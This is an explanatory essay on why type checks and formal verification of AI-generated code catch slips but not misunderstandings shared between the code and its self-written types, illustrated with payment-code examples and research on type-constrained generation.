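# Checking generated code against types written by the same generator

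## What does a type checker establish when one author writes both the code and the types?

A type is a label for a kind of value in a computer program, such as a piece of text, a whole number, or a list of customer records. Programmers write types into their code, and a tool called a type checker reads the code before it runs and reports any place where a value has a different type from the one the code requires. AI models now write a great deal of code, and they often write the types too. Here, "the generator" means the AI model or coding agent that writes both. When the checker reports no errors, the generator's code agrees with the generator's types. That is useful to know, but how useful depends on the kind of mistake the generator made.

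### What a checker and a verifier compare

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output, and its type signature gives the types of both. In Python, the line `def greeting(name: str) -> str:` begins a function that takes text (`str`, for "string") and returns text. Each `str` is a type annotation, and a type written out this way is a declared type. An inferred type is one that a tool derives from the code itself. For example, TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, gives the variable in `let myName = "Alice"` the type `string` without an annotation.

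Python and TypeScript both leave annotations optional. Van Rossum, Lehtosalo and Langa (2014) write in *PEP 484*, which standardised type hints for Python, that they have no desire to make the hints mandatory, even by convention. Python does not check the hints while a program runs. A programmer who wants them checked runs a separate tool, which either gives an unannotated function the most general type possible or skips it. Both languages also have features that switch off checking for a value or a line. TypeScript allows a value of type `any` anywhere, and a Python `cast` makes the checker accept whatever type the programmer names. A pass therefore covers only the annotated parts of a program that the author has not exempted.

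The checker compares an annotated function's body with its signature, testing it "for consistency with the given annotations", in the words of van Rossum and colleagues. It also compares every call with the signature. *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the TypeScript handbook, gives the example of a function `greet` that declares its input to be a string. The compiler rejects the call `greet(42)` because 42 is a number. In both comparisons the checker takes the signature as given and does not use the user's request.

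Types describe a program fairly coarsely, and a specification can describe it in more detail. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) defines a specification as a machine-checkable contract, usually made of preconditions (what must hold before a function runs) and postconditions (what must hold when it finishes). A verifier is the tool that tests code against such a contract.

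The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, illustrates this with a method that takes two whole numbers, x and y. The method returns `more`, which is x + y, and `less`, which is x − y. Its postcondition is that `less` < x < `more`. Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition fails when y is zero or negative. Once the author adds the precondition that y is greater than zero, Dafny can prove the postcondition. Every caller must then establish that y is positive, and may rely on the postcondition. The proof holds for all permitted inputs, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

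A Dafny proof is a much stronger result than a type check, but it still shows only that the code matches its annotations, "(assuming they are correct, of course!)", as the Dafny tutorial puts it. One of the tutorial's examples is a method for absolute values whose postcondition is that the result is never negative. The method still verifies if its body is replaced with one that returns 0 for every input. Its contract is a weak specification, one so permissive that wrong programs satisfy it. This weakness also affects callers, because Dafny uses only the method's contract, not its body, when it checks the code that calls it.

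### The user's intent is not an input

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give this a precise form. In slightly simplified notation, let U be the set of programs that the user would accept. Let S be the set of programs that satisfy the written statement, whether that statement is a type signature or a full specification. Let p be the program that the generator produced. Then

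- consistency means that p is in S, and
- correctness means that p is in U.

A checker or verifier tests whether p is in S. It follows that p is in U only if S lies inside U, so that the user would accept every program the statement allows. Checking p against S doesn't show whether that condition holds, because the tool isn't given U. Councilman and colleagues point out that nobody can test membership in U directly, because only the user knows what belongs there and the user they have in mind can't read the programming language.

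The request the user typed is also distinct from U. A request such as "create a file at /some/path" leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions, some of which the user has in mind and some of which depend on the machine. The request is still the best public evidence of what the user wants, but the tools don't read it either. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) connects this with Barry Boehm's 1984 distinction between verification (building the product right), which is all a verifier does, and validation (building the right product).

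The statement can be wrong in two ways. If S is too large, as with the absolute-value contract, buggy programs pass. If S is in the wrong place, the tool also rejects correct programs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* describes both failures. A faithful specification allows exactly the behaviour that meets the requirement.

### Cents and euros

Suppose a shop stores the amount of each order as a plain whole number, in cents. The owner asks a coding agent to add card payments and doesn't mention the unit. The generator assumes euros and writes this:

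```python
Euros = NewType("Euros", float)

def charge(card: str, amount: Euros) -> str:
    return bank.debit(card, euros=amount)   # returns a receipt number

def settle(order: Order) -> str:
    return charge(order.card, Euros(order.amount))
```

The code is careful by ordinary standards. Python's `NewType` makes a type distinct from the one underneath it, so the checker would reject a bare number passed to `charge`. Here `settle` passes a value of type `Euros`, `charge` takes `Euros`, and both functions return text as declared. The code therefore type-checks, but for an order of 1,250 cents, which is 12.50 euros, it sends the bank a charge of 1,250 euros.

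The generator's mistaken belief about the unit enters the code at `Euros(order.amount)`. The expression leaves the number unchanged, although it looks like a conversion. Van Rossum and colleagues specify that the function `NewType` creates simply returns its argument at run time. Its only effect is on the checker, which from that point treats the number as an amount in euros because the generator labelled it so. The distinct type worked as intended by requiring the code's author to state the unit, but that author was the generator.

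More types from the same author don't help catch a wrong unit. The generator might write forty more callers and a refund function, all in `Euros`, and they would repeat the mistake and still pass the check. Worse, if one caller has the right unit and passes a value of a distinct type `Cents`, the checker reports an error in that caller, even though it is the correct one.

A plain alias would give the checker even less information than `NewType` does, because an alias is just a second name for an existing type. In TypeScript, for example, `UserInputSanitizedString` can be an alias for ordinary `string`, meant for cleaned-up user input. A variable that holds sanitised text will then accept any raw string without a compiler error. Similarly, the alias `Euros` for a number type may inform a human reader, but the checker will accept any other value of that number type in its place.

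A specification would not have caught the mistake if the generator wrote it from the same belief. The generator would write a postcondition that the customer's balance falls by `order.amount` euros, and a verifier would prove it. Amster and colleagues give a similar example, in which the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the contract describes the list without its last element. The contract verifies because the body makes the same mistake. Their Dafny benchmark contains 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and contract, derived from textbook programs by altering the requirement, the contract, or the contract and body together. All 182 programs verify by design, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, but the verifier's verdict can't distinguish any of these pairs from a sound one.

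### Slips and shared misunderstandings

The same generator, with the same types, might also write this:

```python
def last_receipt(card: str) -> str:
    return [r.number for r in receipts if r.card == card]
```

The signature declares a single receipt number, but the body returns a list of them. The checker can report this conflict without any information about the shop, because the generator recorded its plan in the signature and then wrote code that contradicts it. An error like this, in which the code departs from what its author meant, is a slip. The mistake about euros is a shared misunderstanding, a misreading of the requirement that appears in both the code and the statement the tool checks it against.

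Self-written types help catch slips because they record the same plan as the code, in a much shorter form. A slip tends to be local, such as forgetting to take the last element of a list, or changing a function in one file and missing a caller in another. Only a matching slip in the signature would hide it. A misreading happens before the author writes either the code or the types, so it goes into both.

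The TypeScript handbook describes its checker mostly as a way to catch slips: typos, misread library interfaces, and wrong assumptions about how code behaves when it runs. Models also make errors that a compiler can find. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) counts them in TypeScript from six open-weight models, with and without a method that applies typing rules during generation. Misread library interfaces differ slightly from the other slips because a library's types usually come from its maintainers or from volunteers. In that case, the checker compares the generated code with types the generator didn't write, though those types describe the library and not the shop.

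A type error doesn't show whether the code or the type is wrong. The generator can fix `last_receipt` by returning only the final element, or it can change the declared `str` to `list[str]`. Either change removes the error, though changing the type causes another if a caller still expects a single value. Only returning the final element restores the original plan, so the benefit of checking depends partly on how the generator responds to the error.

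Human programmers also write their own types, and one who misreads a requirement will write the misreading into the signature too, so the logic of S and U is the same whoever the author is. But the other safeguards have changed. Lahiri (2026) observes in *Intent Formalization* that a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through domain knowledge and conversation, while many users now accept generated code with little or no review. A developer who had worked at the shop for a week would probably know that it stores cents. Without that knowledge or a reviewer, users rely more on the type checker's pass as evidence that the code is correct.

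Councilman and colleagues asked six language models to write a program in Ansible, a language for configuring remote machines, that would "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". They meant a copy from one place to another on the remote machine. All six models misread the request and produced only code that copies the file from the controlling machine to the remote one, possibly because that is the default of Ansible's copy module. A single prompt can't show how often such misreadings happen. But if any of the models had then written a specification for its own program, it would presumably have specified the same copy.

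### Where the statement gets its information

A check is independent if it compares the code with a statement that does not share the code's errors. Nobody can list those errors in advance, so in practice one has to ask where the statement's information came from. The information in `Euros` came from the generator's guess about the unit, and so did the code.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models help decide whether software behaves correctly, and sorts such checks in much this way. Mughal and Bilal identify seven sources that one could point to in order to defend a pass or a fail, including a specification, the code itself, a separate implementation, the model's own knowledge and a person's judgement. They acknowledge that their ranking of these sources is a conceptual argument, not a measured result. Their scheme counts any explicit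 description of intended behaviour that people can inspect as a specification, even one the model has made up, so the generator's own `Euros` signature would seem to belong in the same class as the shop's data manual. To distinguish the two, one also has to ask what the author of each specification was reading.

A type written by reading the code can protect the program's present behaviour against later changes, but it won't reveal a bug that is already there. Mughal and Bilal use a leap-year function as their running example. If the programmer had forgotten the rule about centuries, a check derived from the code would record 1900 as a leap year and pass from then on. The effect has been measured in tests, which describe a program's behaviour more simply than types do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which fault detection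 fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote their tests from faulty code. Adding the requirement to the prompt does not always solve the problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both the requirement and the code. Where the code was wrong, some of the resulting specifications were weak, and others copied the code's wrong behaviour.

A type signature written by a separate process from the requirement alone is, in principle, a better check. If the shop owner's request mentions cents anywhere, the second process may pick that up, and the type checker would then reject code that passes `Euros` where the signature requires `Cents`. If the request is only "charge the customer for the order", the second process also has to guess the unit.

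Having another model do that second reading brings in different training and perhaps different habits, though the six models with the copy command all made the same guess. Mughal and Bilal rank independence as strongest for a reference program developed separately, weaker for a comparison among existing programs, and weakest for agreement among several versions from one model. Researchers can measure how often separately generated versions fail together.

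That leaves a person to judge whether the specification is right. Lahiri holds that the user is the only authority on this, and Councilman and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their definition of U. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) also accepts a known correct solution or an existing test suite as a trusted reference, alongside a specification that a human has confirmed, but notes that generated code typically lacks any such reference. Even experts can overlook subtle errors of meaning in a specification, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes. A reviewer who approves `amount: Euros` because all the code around it is in euros adds no information, whereas an owner who declares the parameter as `Cents` does.

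Even an independent statement has to be able to express the difference that matters. Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. A user who wanted the second result could write the signature themselves, with a list of integers in and a list of integers out, and code that produced the first would still pass the type checker. A postcondition could reject that code by requiring that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input.

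## How many wrong programs can a type signature rule out?

The integer-list signature fits both readings of "remove duplicates". For simple types, one can count exactly how many functions fit a signature. If the user wants a particular one of these functions, the rest are wrong programs that a type checker will accept.

### Counting the functions that fit

The count is simplest for total functions, which return a value for every input and so never crash or run forever. Two programs count as one function if they return the same output for every input, even if their code differs.

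The type Bool has two values, true and false. A function from Bool to Bool can return either value for true and either value for false, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such functions. One returns its input, one returns the opposite, one always returns true, and one always returns false. Two Bools have four possible combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 functions take two Bools and return one. A user who wants "and", which is true only when both inputs are true, would reject the other fifteen, but all sixteen type-check.

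If the input type has n values and the output type has m, then mⁿ functions fit the signature. A 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so there are about 2^(4.3 billion) functions that take one and return a Bool. They include the correct leap-year function and one that omits the rule about centuries. The signature excludes functions that return text or need a second argument, but it doesn't specify which years are leap years.

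### When a function can't inspect its data

A more general signature can fit far fewer functions. Many languages allow a type variable in a signature, a name such as `a` that stands for whatever type the caller chooses. A function from `a` to `a` has to work for every type, including ones not yet defined, so it has no operation to apply to the value it receives and no way to make another value of the same type. It can only return the value it received, so exactly one total function fits.

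Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method. From a function's type alone, without seeing its code, he derives a law that every function of that type obeys. The property behind these laws is parametricity, which means that general code behaves the same way for every type. For a function f from `a` to `a`, the law is

g(f(x)) = f(g(x))

for every function g and every input x. To see why this leaves only one f, pick any value c and let g be the function that ignores its input and returns c. The left side is then c and the right side is f(c), so f(c) = c. Since c could be any value, f always returns its input.

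For a function r from lists of `a` to lists of `a`, the law is

map(g, r(xs)) = r(map(g, xs))

where map(g, xs) applies g to every element of the list xs. It makes no difference whether one changes the elements before or after applying r. Wadler's explanation is that r has no operations on the elements, so it can only rearrange the list without regard to the values in it. Rearranging has a broad sense here: r can drop elements or repeat them, but it can't make new ones or choose among them by value.

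Reversing a list obeys the law, but removing its odd numbers doesn't. Starting from 1, 2, 3, removing the odd numbers and then adding one to what remains gives 3, while adding one first and then removing the odd numbers gives 2, 4. (Wadler uses the same function, though the results printed in the paper don't match its definition.) Removing odd numbers isn't a counterexample to the law, because the function only works on integers and so has a narrower type.

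Infinitely many functions still fit the general list signature, including one that reverses the list, one that appends it to itself, and one that returns an empty list. But each of them works by position alone, which makes tests much more informative. If a function r with this signature turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, it reverses every list of three elements, whatever they are.

A signature from integer lists to integer lists allows many wrong programs. A function fits it whether it sorts the list, reverses it, adds one to every element, always returns an empty list, or always returns a list containing only the number 7. Even if a program returns the correct result for the list 1, 2, 3, the signature doesn't guarantee a correct result for 1, 2, 4.

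The author can't always choose the general signature, because many tasks depend on the values. Removing duplicates requires comparing elements, so neither reading of that request fits the general list signature. Wadler types a similar function by giving it an equality test as an extra argument, and both readings fit once that argument is added. Most business code is even further from the general case. For example, a function that charges a card has to work with amounts of money.

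### What the law assumes

Wadler proves his results for a small formal language in which every program terminates. Ordinary languages allow unlimited recursion, so a function from `a` to `a` may also run forever. The list law then holds only when g is strict, meaning that g fails to return whenever evaluating its input fails to finish. Wadler calls this a significant restriction.

The law also fails if code can find out what it is handling. University of Cambridge's *Parametricity*, a chapter of course notes, contrasts parametric code, which behaves uniformly for all types, with ad-hoc code, whose behaviour can depend on the type. Wadler shows that a built-in equality test for values of every type is already enough to break the law. Python and TypeScript have such a test, and both let a program inspect a value's type as it runs. This TypeScript function therefore passes the checker, although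 it drops every number from the list:

```typescript
function tidy<T>(xs: T[]): T[] {
  return xs.filter(x => typeof x !== "number");
}
```

The function can break the law without an escape hatch, a feature that switches checking off. With TypeScript's `any`, it could also put made-up elements into the list. Functions in both languages can also do things their signatures don't mention, such as deleting a file. In these languages the law describes how well-behaved general code works, but the checker doesn't enforce it.

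### Two accounts of one type

Authors can also narrow a signature by splitting one type into several. Suppose the shop from the earlier example needs refunds:

```python
def refund(payer: str, payee: str, cents: int) -> str:
    return bank.transfer(payer, payee, cents)   # returns a receipt number

refund(customer, shop, 1250)
```

The last line has its arguments in the wrong order. The shop should be the payer, but the customer pays another 12.50 euros instead of getting a refund. Both account numbers are text, so the checker reports no error. Two arguments of the same type can go in two orders and three can go in six, and every order type-checks.

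Distinct types leave only one order:

```python
ShopAccount = NewType("ShopAccount", str)
CustomerAccount = NewType("CustomerAccount", str)

def refund(payer: ShopAccount, payee: CustomerAccount, cents: int) -> str:
    return bank.transfer(payer, payee, cents)
```

If `shop` is a `ShopAccount` and `customer` is a `CustomerAccount`, the checker rejects a call that swaps them. But if the author keeps both as plain text and labels them only in the call, the checker accepts `refund(ShopAccount(customer), CustomerAccount(shop), 1250)`, even though the accounts are swapped. Labeling each account once, where its number enters the program, is safer because the checker then rejects a mix-up in any later call. It would still miss a swap inside `refund`, because `bank.transfer` takes plain text for both accounts.

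Checking the code against the signature protects against slips. A generator that consistently treated customers as the ones who pay for refunds would write the two types in the wrong order in the signature as well, so the check would miss the error.

Finer types can help more when the danger is known in advance. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) tested open-source models writing code in Scala, a language with a detailed type system. Asking the models directly for more secure code often failed, but a pipeline that steered them towards using the type system substantially reduced missing input checks and injection flaws, in which a program runs hostile input as a command. Unchecked input is a hazard in almost any program, so a model can guard against it without knowing much about what the user wants.

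### The 94% figure

Advocates of typed languages often cite a statistic that appears to put the ceiling much higher, but it covers only compilation errors. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* reports that 94% of compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures, then wrongly extends the figure to failures in general: "Imagine how much your projects would improve if 94% of your failures went away!" GitHub's tone is playful, but InfoQ (2026) cites the same figure seriously to support the claim that static typing catches AI mistakes before they reach production.

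*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* tested six models with between 2 and 34 billion parameters: Gemma 2 in three sizes, DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python, and repaired code that didn't compile, using TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were failed type checks and the other 6% were syntax errors. Besides mismatched types, type checks here catch many other errors, such as the use of an undeclared name or a function that might end without returning a value.

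The 94% is a share of the errors that stopped a program from compiling, so it excludes programs that compile but return the wrong answer.

The same paper's results also allow an estimate of how many wrong programs the compiler rejected. In the writing task, the models produced 6,120 programs without type constraints. The pass rates imply that about 2,540 of these were wrong. Only 540 of the wrong programs failed to compile, so roughly four in five passed the type checker. The compiler rejected 11% of the wrong programs from the largest Gemma 2 and 28% of those from CodeLlama, with the other models in between.

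*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment with the same six models. At the lowest randomness setting, 98.1% of Qwen2.5's HumanEval programs compiled but only 82.3% passed their tests, so about nine in ten of its wrong programs compiled. The share of wrong programs that compiled ranged from 82% to 94% across the six models. It was somewhat lower on MBPP, at 74% and 82% for the two models tested there.

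Removing type errors also did little for correctness. The method in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* blocks ill-typed code during generation. In the writing task, it cut compilation errors by more than half but raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only 3.5% in relative terms. Biagiola and colleagues found that this share usually fell. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) gives a small Java example in which the task was to return the first odd element of a list, or −1 by default. The model's program used an undeclared variable. Type constraints removed that error, but the program was still wrong.

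A type error doesn't always mean that the program behaves incorrectly. In one case from the original paper, TypeScript infers that an empty list can never hold anything, then rejects code that adds a number to it. An extra annotation fixes the error. The prompts also supplied each function's header, so the models had to match signatures they hadn't written. A generator that writes its own signatures would presumably run into fewer conflicts.

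Even as a share of compilation errors, the 94% figure depends on the language and on how one sorts the errors. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified errors in code from seven models in four languages. Incompatible types made up about 20% of compilation errors in C++, 22% in C, and 43% in both Java and Rust. The most common error in C++ was a missing import, at 57%. They counted missing imports and undeclared names separately from incompatible types, but most of these would probably have come under type checks in the TypeScript study. They left out programs with wrong outputs because classifying those requires judging what the program was meant to do, whereas the compiler labels each compilation error.

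The six models in the TypeScript study date from 2023 and 2024, and the exact shares won't apply to current coding agents. An agent that runs the compiler and fixes the reported errors will deliver code with very few type errors, so nearly all the remaining bugs will be ones the type checker didn't catch.

GitHub bases its case for typed languages on more than the 94% figure. Its *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* makes the true and useful point that declaring `x: string` rules out every operation that doesn't work on text. TypeScript also became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. But in GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, gives another reason for the language's success with AI. He says models write best in the languages they were trained on most, and they were trained on a great deal of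 TypeScript.

Direct comparisons are few and inconclusive. In the case study *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 41.7% of 48 commits in mainly TypeScript work were fixes, compared with 48.4% of 95 commits in mainly Python work. Chance could easily produce that gap with so few commits. Under a weaker model, the shares were 63.3% for TypeScript and 86.8% for Python. The wider gap is consistent with the compiler catching errors early, but the two languages may have been used for different kinds of work.

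In March 2026, Endoh had Claude Opus 4.6 build a small version of Git, the version-control tool, for *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* Python passed the tests in all 40 runs both with and without a strict type checker, and the checker made the work take 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. The model had been told to make those tests pass, so the passes are weak evidence about errors elsewhere in the code. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, which doesn't require types, acknowledges that type errors may remain on paths the tests never reached.

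## Does a declared type say more about intent than an inferred one?

In many languages an author can leave out most types, because the compiler infers them from the code. Inferred types take no effort and never go out of date. But they come entirely from the program, so they can't record something the author meant but didn't implement. A declared type can, unless the author copied it from the code.

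### How inference works

Damas and Milner (1982), in *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*, studied ML, a language whose programmers need not write any types. Their example is `map`, the function from the previous section that applies f to every element of a list. In Python-like notation, with more readable names, it is

```python
def map(f, s):
    if empty(s):
        return []
    return prepend(f(first(s)), map(f, rest(s)))
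```

Here `first` returns the first element of a list, `rest` returns everything after it, and `prepend` puts an element in front of a list. The compiler already has types for these helpers, so each use of one constrains the types of f and s:

- `empty(s)` requires s to be a list. Call the unknown type of its elements A.
- `first(s)` is then an A, so f must accept an A. Call the unknown type of its result B.
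- `prepend` requires an element and a list of the same type. The element is a B, so the recursive call must return a list of B, and therefore so must `map` itself.
- `[]` fits any list type, so the first `return` causes no conflict.

Nothing in the code settles what A and B are, so they stay as type variables. The inferred type takes a function from A to B and a list of A, and returns a list of B. This is the principal type of `map`, the most general one it has. Every other type for `map` comes from filling in the variables, for example with whole numbers for A and text for B. Damas and Milner prove that if an expression in the core of ML has any type at all, their algorithm finds a principal one. (It solves the constraints as it goes instead of collecting them first, but the result is the same.)

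The solving step is called unification. It takes two types that have to be equal and looks for the least specific way to fill in their variables that makes them equal. If there isn't one, say because one type is Bool and the other is a list, the compiler reports a type error. Inference therefore catches mistakes where two parts of the program require the same value to have incompatible types. Damas and Milner, writing after ML had been in use for several years, count error detection among its strongest features.

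If the author forgets to apply f, the last line becomes `return prepend(first(s), map(f, rest(s)))`, and the function returns a copy of its input. Inference finds no conflict, because the body no longer calls f. The principal type changes to fit the bug, so the function now takes a value of any type and a list of A, and returns a list of A. If the author had declared the original type, the compiler would have rejected this body for returning a list of A where the declaration requires a list of B.

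A programmer who reads the new inferred type might notice that f no longer has to be a function, and find the bug that way. Inference helps because it gives a short, accurate description of the code, but the programmer has to compare that description with what the code was meant to do.

### One address or a list of them

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples keeps several email addresses for each customer, with one marked for invoices. The generator writes a TypeScript function to look it up:

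```typescript
function invoiceEmail(customer: Customer) {
  return customer.emails.filter(e => e.forInvoices).map(e => e.address);
}
```

In TypeScript, `filter` returns a list even when only one element matches, so this is the same mistake as in the earlier `last_receipt`. Here, though, no return type is declared, so the compiler infers `string[]`, a list of strings, and reports no error.

Whether anyone hears of the slip then depends on the callers. If one of them contains `mailer.send(invoiceEmail(customer), invoice)`, and `send` takes a single string, the compiler reports an error on that line. The line is correct and may be in a different file from the mistake. A generator that has just read `invoiceEmail`, or just written it, might instead produce a caller that fits:

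```typescript
for (const address of invoiceEmail(customer)) {
  mailer.send(address, invoice);
}
```

This compiles, and it works while each customer has exactly one marked address. If somebody later corrects `invoiceEmail` to return a single string, the loop still compiles, because looping over a string in TypeScript gives its characters, each of which is also a string. The shop would then try to send the invoice to each character of the address.

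Adding `: string` after the parameter list moves the error to the `return` line inside `invoiceEmail`, and the compiler reports it even if the function has no callers yet.

Klabnik's *Rust's Golden Rule* describes a similar case in Rust, which requires function signatures. A function prints a whole number and then returns it. Klabnik comments out the final line, so the function no longer returns anything useful. If Rust inferred signatures, the function would still compile, and the compiler would report an error at `y + 1` in another module, where the programmer hadn't been working. The real compiler points to the function and suggests a fix.

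A slip can be harder to notice in numeric code, because so many operations accept numbers. *Explicit specification of function types*, a post on a mailing list for Haskell beginners, describes a function that computes `(n * 45 + 10) / 3`. The poster mistakenly typed `/`, which divides numbers with fractions, instead of `div`, which divides whole numbers. With the signature `Int -> Int`, the compiler would report the error in the function. Without the signature, the function compiles, and a cryptic message appears in another module that passes it a whole number. If every caller passed fractional numbers, there would presumably be no message.

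### What language designers chose, and why

Rust infers the types of local variables but not those of a function's parameters and result. The FAQ that Rust published before its first stable release says this lets inference look at one function at a time and spares human readers from running an inference algorithm over a whole library to guess what a function takes. *Functions*, a chapter in Brown University's edition of the Rust handbook, calls the requirement to declare these types deliberate and says it lets the compiler give more helpful error messages. Rust's *Closures*, another chapter, says small inline functions are usually exempt because, unlike named functions, their types aren't part of an interface that other people use.

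Klabnik sums up the design as a rule for conflicts, in which "the signature is right and the body is wrong." The rule is only a convention, since the mistake can be in the signature, but it lets the compiler check each function in isolation. It also makes the compiler reject some safe code. Rust normally allows only one piece of code at a time to hold permission to modify a value. In Klabnik's example, a point has two methods, one that gives permission to change its x coordinate and one for its y coordinate. Both signatures apply to the whole point, so the compiler rejects a function that uses the two together, even though their bodies use different fields.

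OCaml infers types throughout a program, but an author can add a separate interface file that lists what a module offers to other modules, with types. The compiler then checks the module against that file. Writing the file first gives much the same protection as declaring signatures. However, the compiler can also print the interface it has inferred, and an author who saves that output as the interface file has only declared what the code already does.

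Haskell also infers types, but its users encourage signatures on top-level functions. HaskellWiki's *Type signatures as good style* recommends them as documentation because not every reader can infer the types unaided. It also gives the example of `asTypeOf`, whose inferred type is too general. The function takes two values and returns the first, so its inferred type lets them have different types. But its purpose is to force them to have the same type, so that a programmer can tell the compiler what type an ambiguous value should have. The body ignores the second value, so this purpose appears only in the declared signature and can't be recovered by analyzing the body.

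*Warnings and sanity-checking*, in the manual for Haskell's main compiler, GHC, gives another example. A function of two arguments always returns true, but its signature requires a type whose values can be tested for equality. GHC can warn that the requirement is redundant, but the manual notes that an author may want to keep it so that a later version of the function can compare its arguments. The present code doesn't contain that information about the author's plans.

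In Python, the type checker mypy doesn't by default check the body of a function that has no annotations, and it treats the result as `Any`, a type that is accepted everywhere. If `invoiceEmail` were written in Python without annotations, mypy would report no error in the function or in a caller that needs a single string. An option makes mypy check such bodies, but the result is still `Any`. Much existing Python code lacks annotations. *Typify* (Aman, Aman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study that found types on fewer than 10% of the places that could have them. In such code, even a type copied from the function's body lets mypy check callers against it.

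### Annotations written after the code

Haskell programmers argued about copying inferred types into source code long before language models. *Signature of a function* (Holdermans, 2005) replies to a message advising beginners to leave signatures out, ask the interpreter for the inferred type, and paste it into the source if it seems helpful as documentation. Holdermans prefers writing the signature first, because that makes a programmer think about what a function should do before working out how. In *haskell for readers*, the programmer joeyh describes a signature written first as telling the compiler what the function should take and return, and asking it to flag code that differs.

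If a signature was pasted from the inferred type, the type checker can't find a mismatch until somebody changes the body, but nobody can tell from the file whether a signature was pasted or written independently. Tools also make pasting easy. For example, GHC's warning about a missing signature includes the inferred type, so the quickest way to silence the warning is to copy that type into the file.

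*Typify*, a tool that infers types for whole Python projects, has a button for this. When a programmer points at an unannotated function, the tool shows the types it has inferred, and clicking "Annotate" inserts them into the source. Aman and colleagues illustrate the inference with a function called `collect_items`:

- A call elsewhere passes `True`, so the parameter gets the type `bool`.
- The line `items = []` creates a list whose element type is still open.
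- `items.append(1)` makes it a list of whole numbers.
- `items.append("x")` makes it a list whose elements may be whole numbers or text, and this becomes the function's return type.

An ML compiler would report a conflict at the last step, since the elements of an ML list must share one type. Python allows mixed lists, so Typify widens the type until both lines fit. If the author meant the function to collect only numbers, the "x" is a mistake, and the button would declare a type that permits it. The first step has a similar weakness, because the tool learns parameter types from existing calls, and a wrong call can influence the type that should have ruled it out.

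A language model that annotates finished code has more information to use, because it also reads names and comments. In *TYPYBENCH*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the type annotations from 50 Python projects, along with any type hints in the documentation text inside the code, and asked models to restore the types. They left the rest of each file unchanged. Their example is a function `greet(name)`, which returns the text "Hello" followed by the name. The code determines the return type but not the parameter's type, because Python can insert a value of almost any type into a piece of text. Dong and colleagues choose text for the parameter based on the names `name` and `greet`.

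The annotation `name: str` is thus narrower than the code requires, and a checker that sees it will reject `greet(42)`, which would have run without trouble. Here a model adds something that constraint solving would have missed. (Typify does use naming conventions, but only as a last resort and with its lowest confidence rating.)

The same kind of evidence might expose the slip in the shop's code. The name `invoiceEmail` is singular, so a model asked to annotate the function could declare `string`, and the compiler would then reject the body. But the model seems more likely to follow the body, which builds a list, and declare `string[]`. Names help most with parameters, because the code often leaves their types open. The code usually determines the type of a return value already, and a wrong return value is the error the annotation is meant to catch.

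Names the generator chose can reflect its misunderstandings too. Human-written names and comments in an existing project are better evidence, because they can contain facts about the shop that the generator never had.

Aman and colleagues criticise model-written annotations because they can vary from run to run and may not fit the surrounding project, whereas Typify always produces the same output for the same code. That criticism is fair when a programmer wants to know what some old code does. Dong and colleagues' scoring reflects a similar goal, since one of their two measures is how few errors mypy reports after the predicted types are added. This makes sense for popular, well-maintained projects whose code is mostly right. But if a model gave a buggy function its intended type, mypy would report an extra error that it would not report if the type matched the bug. Someone looking for bugs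 needs annotations that can conflict with the code, as long as the conflicts come from information about the requirement and not from random variation.

### Annotations written before the code

A declared type can contain information about intent that an inferred one lacks, because the model can write it before the body. Given only the request "find the address to which this customer's invoices go", a model would probably declare that the function returns a single string. It hasn't yet written the `filter` call, so that call can't influence the type. If the body then returns a list, the checker reports the error.

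To some extent, models already declare types first when they write a function in one go, because they produce text from beginning to end and most typed languages put the signature before the body. The body then depends on the signature as well as on the request. This helps prevent slips, since the signature records the plan for the body, but a mistaken signature will also tend to produce a body that agrees with it.

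With coding agents, it is harder to tell whether the type or the function body came first. An agent may draft a function in its reasoning before it writes the signature into a file, or it may write a whole module without annotations and add them afterwards because the project's type checker requires them. The finished file contains the same `-> str` either way, so one would have to look at the agent's log or edit history to find out.

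Dong and colleagues tested only annotations added after the code was written. The six models in the TypeScript study started from headers that somebody else had written. Neither experiment isolates the effect of writing types before or after the code. A study could do that by giving the same model the same tasks twice, once asking for signatures from the request alone and then bodies, and once asking for untyped code and then annotations. It could then compare the share of wrong programs that the checker rejects in each case.

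Counting type errors would be a misleading way to compare writing types before the code with adding them afterwards. Writing the types first should produce more errors, because the signature and the body are more likely to disagree, so adding them afterwards could look better only because the types repeat the code. Planning the types might also improve the code and leave fewer mistakes to catch, so an experiment would have to count the mistakes in both sets of programs, using tests written independently of both.

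## How accurate are the type annotations that models write?

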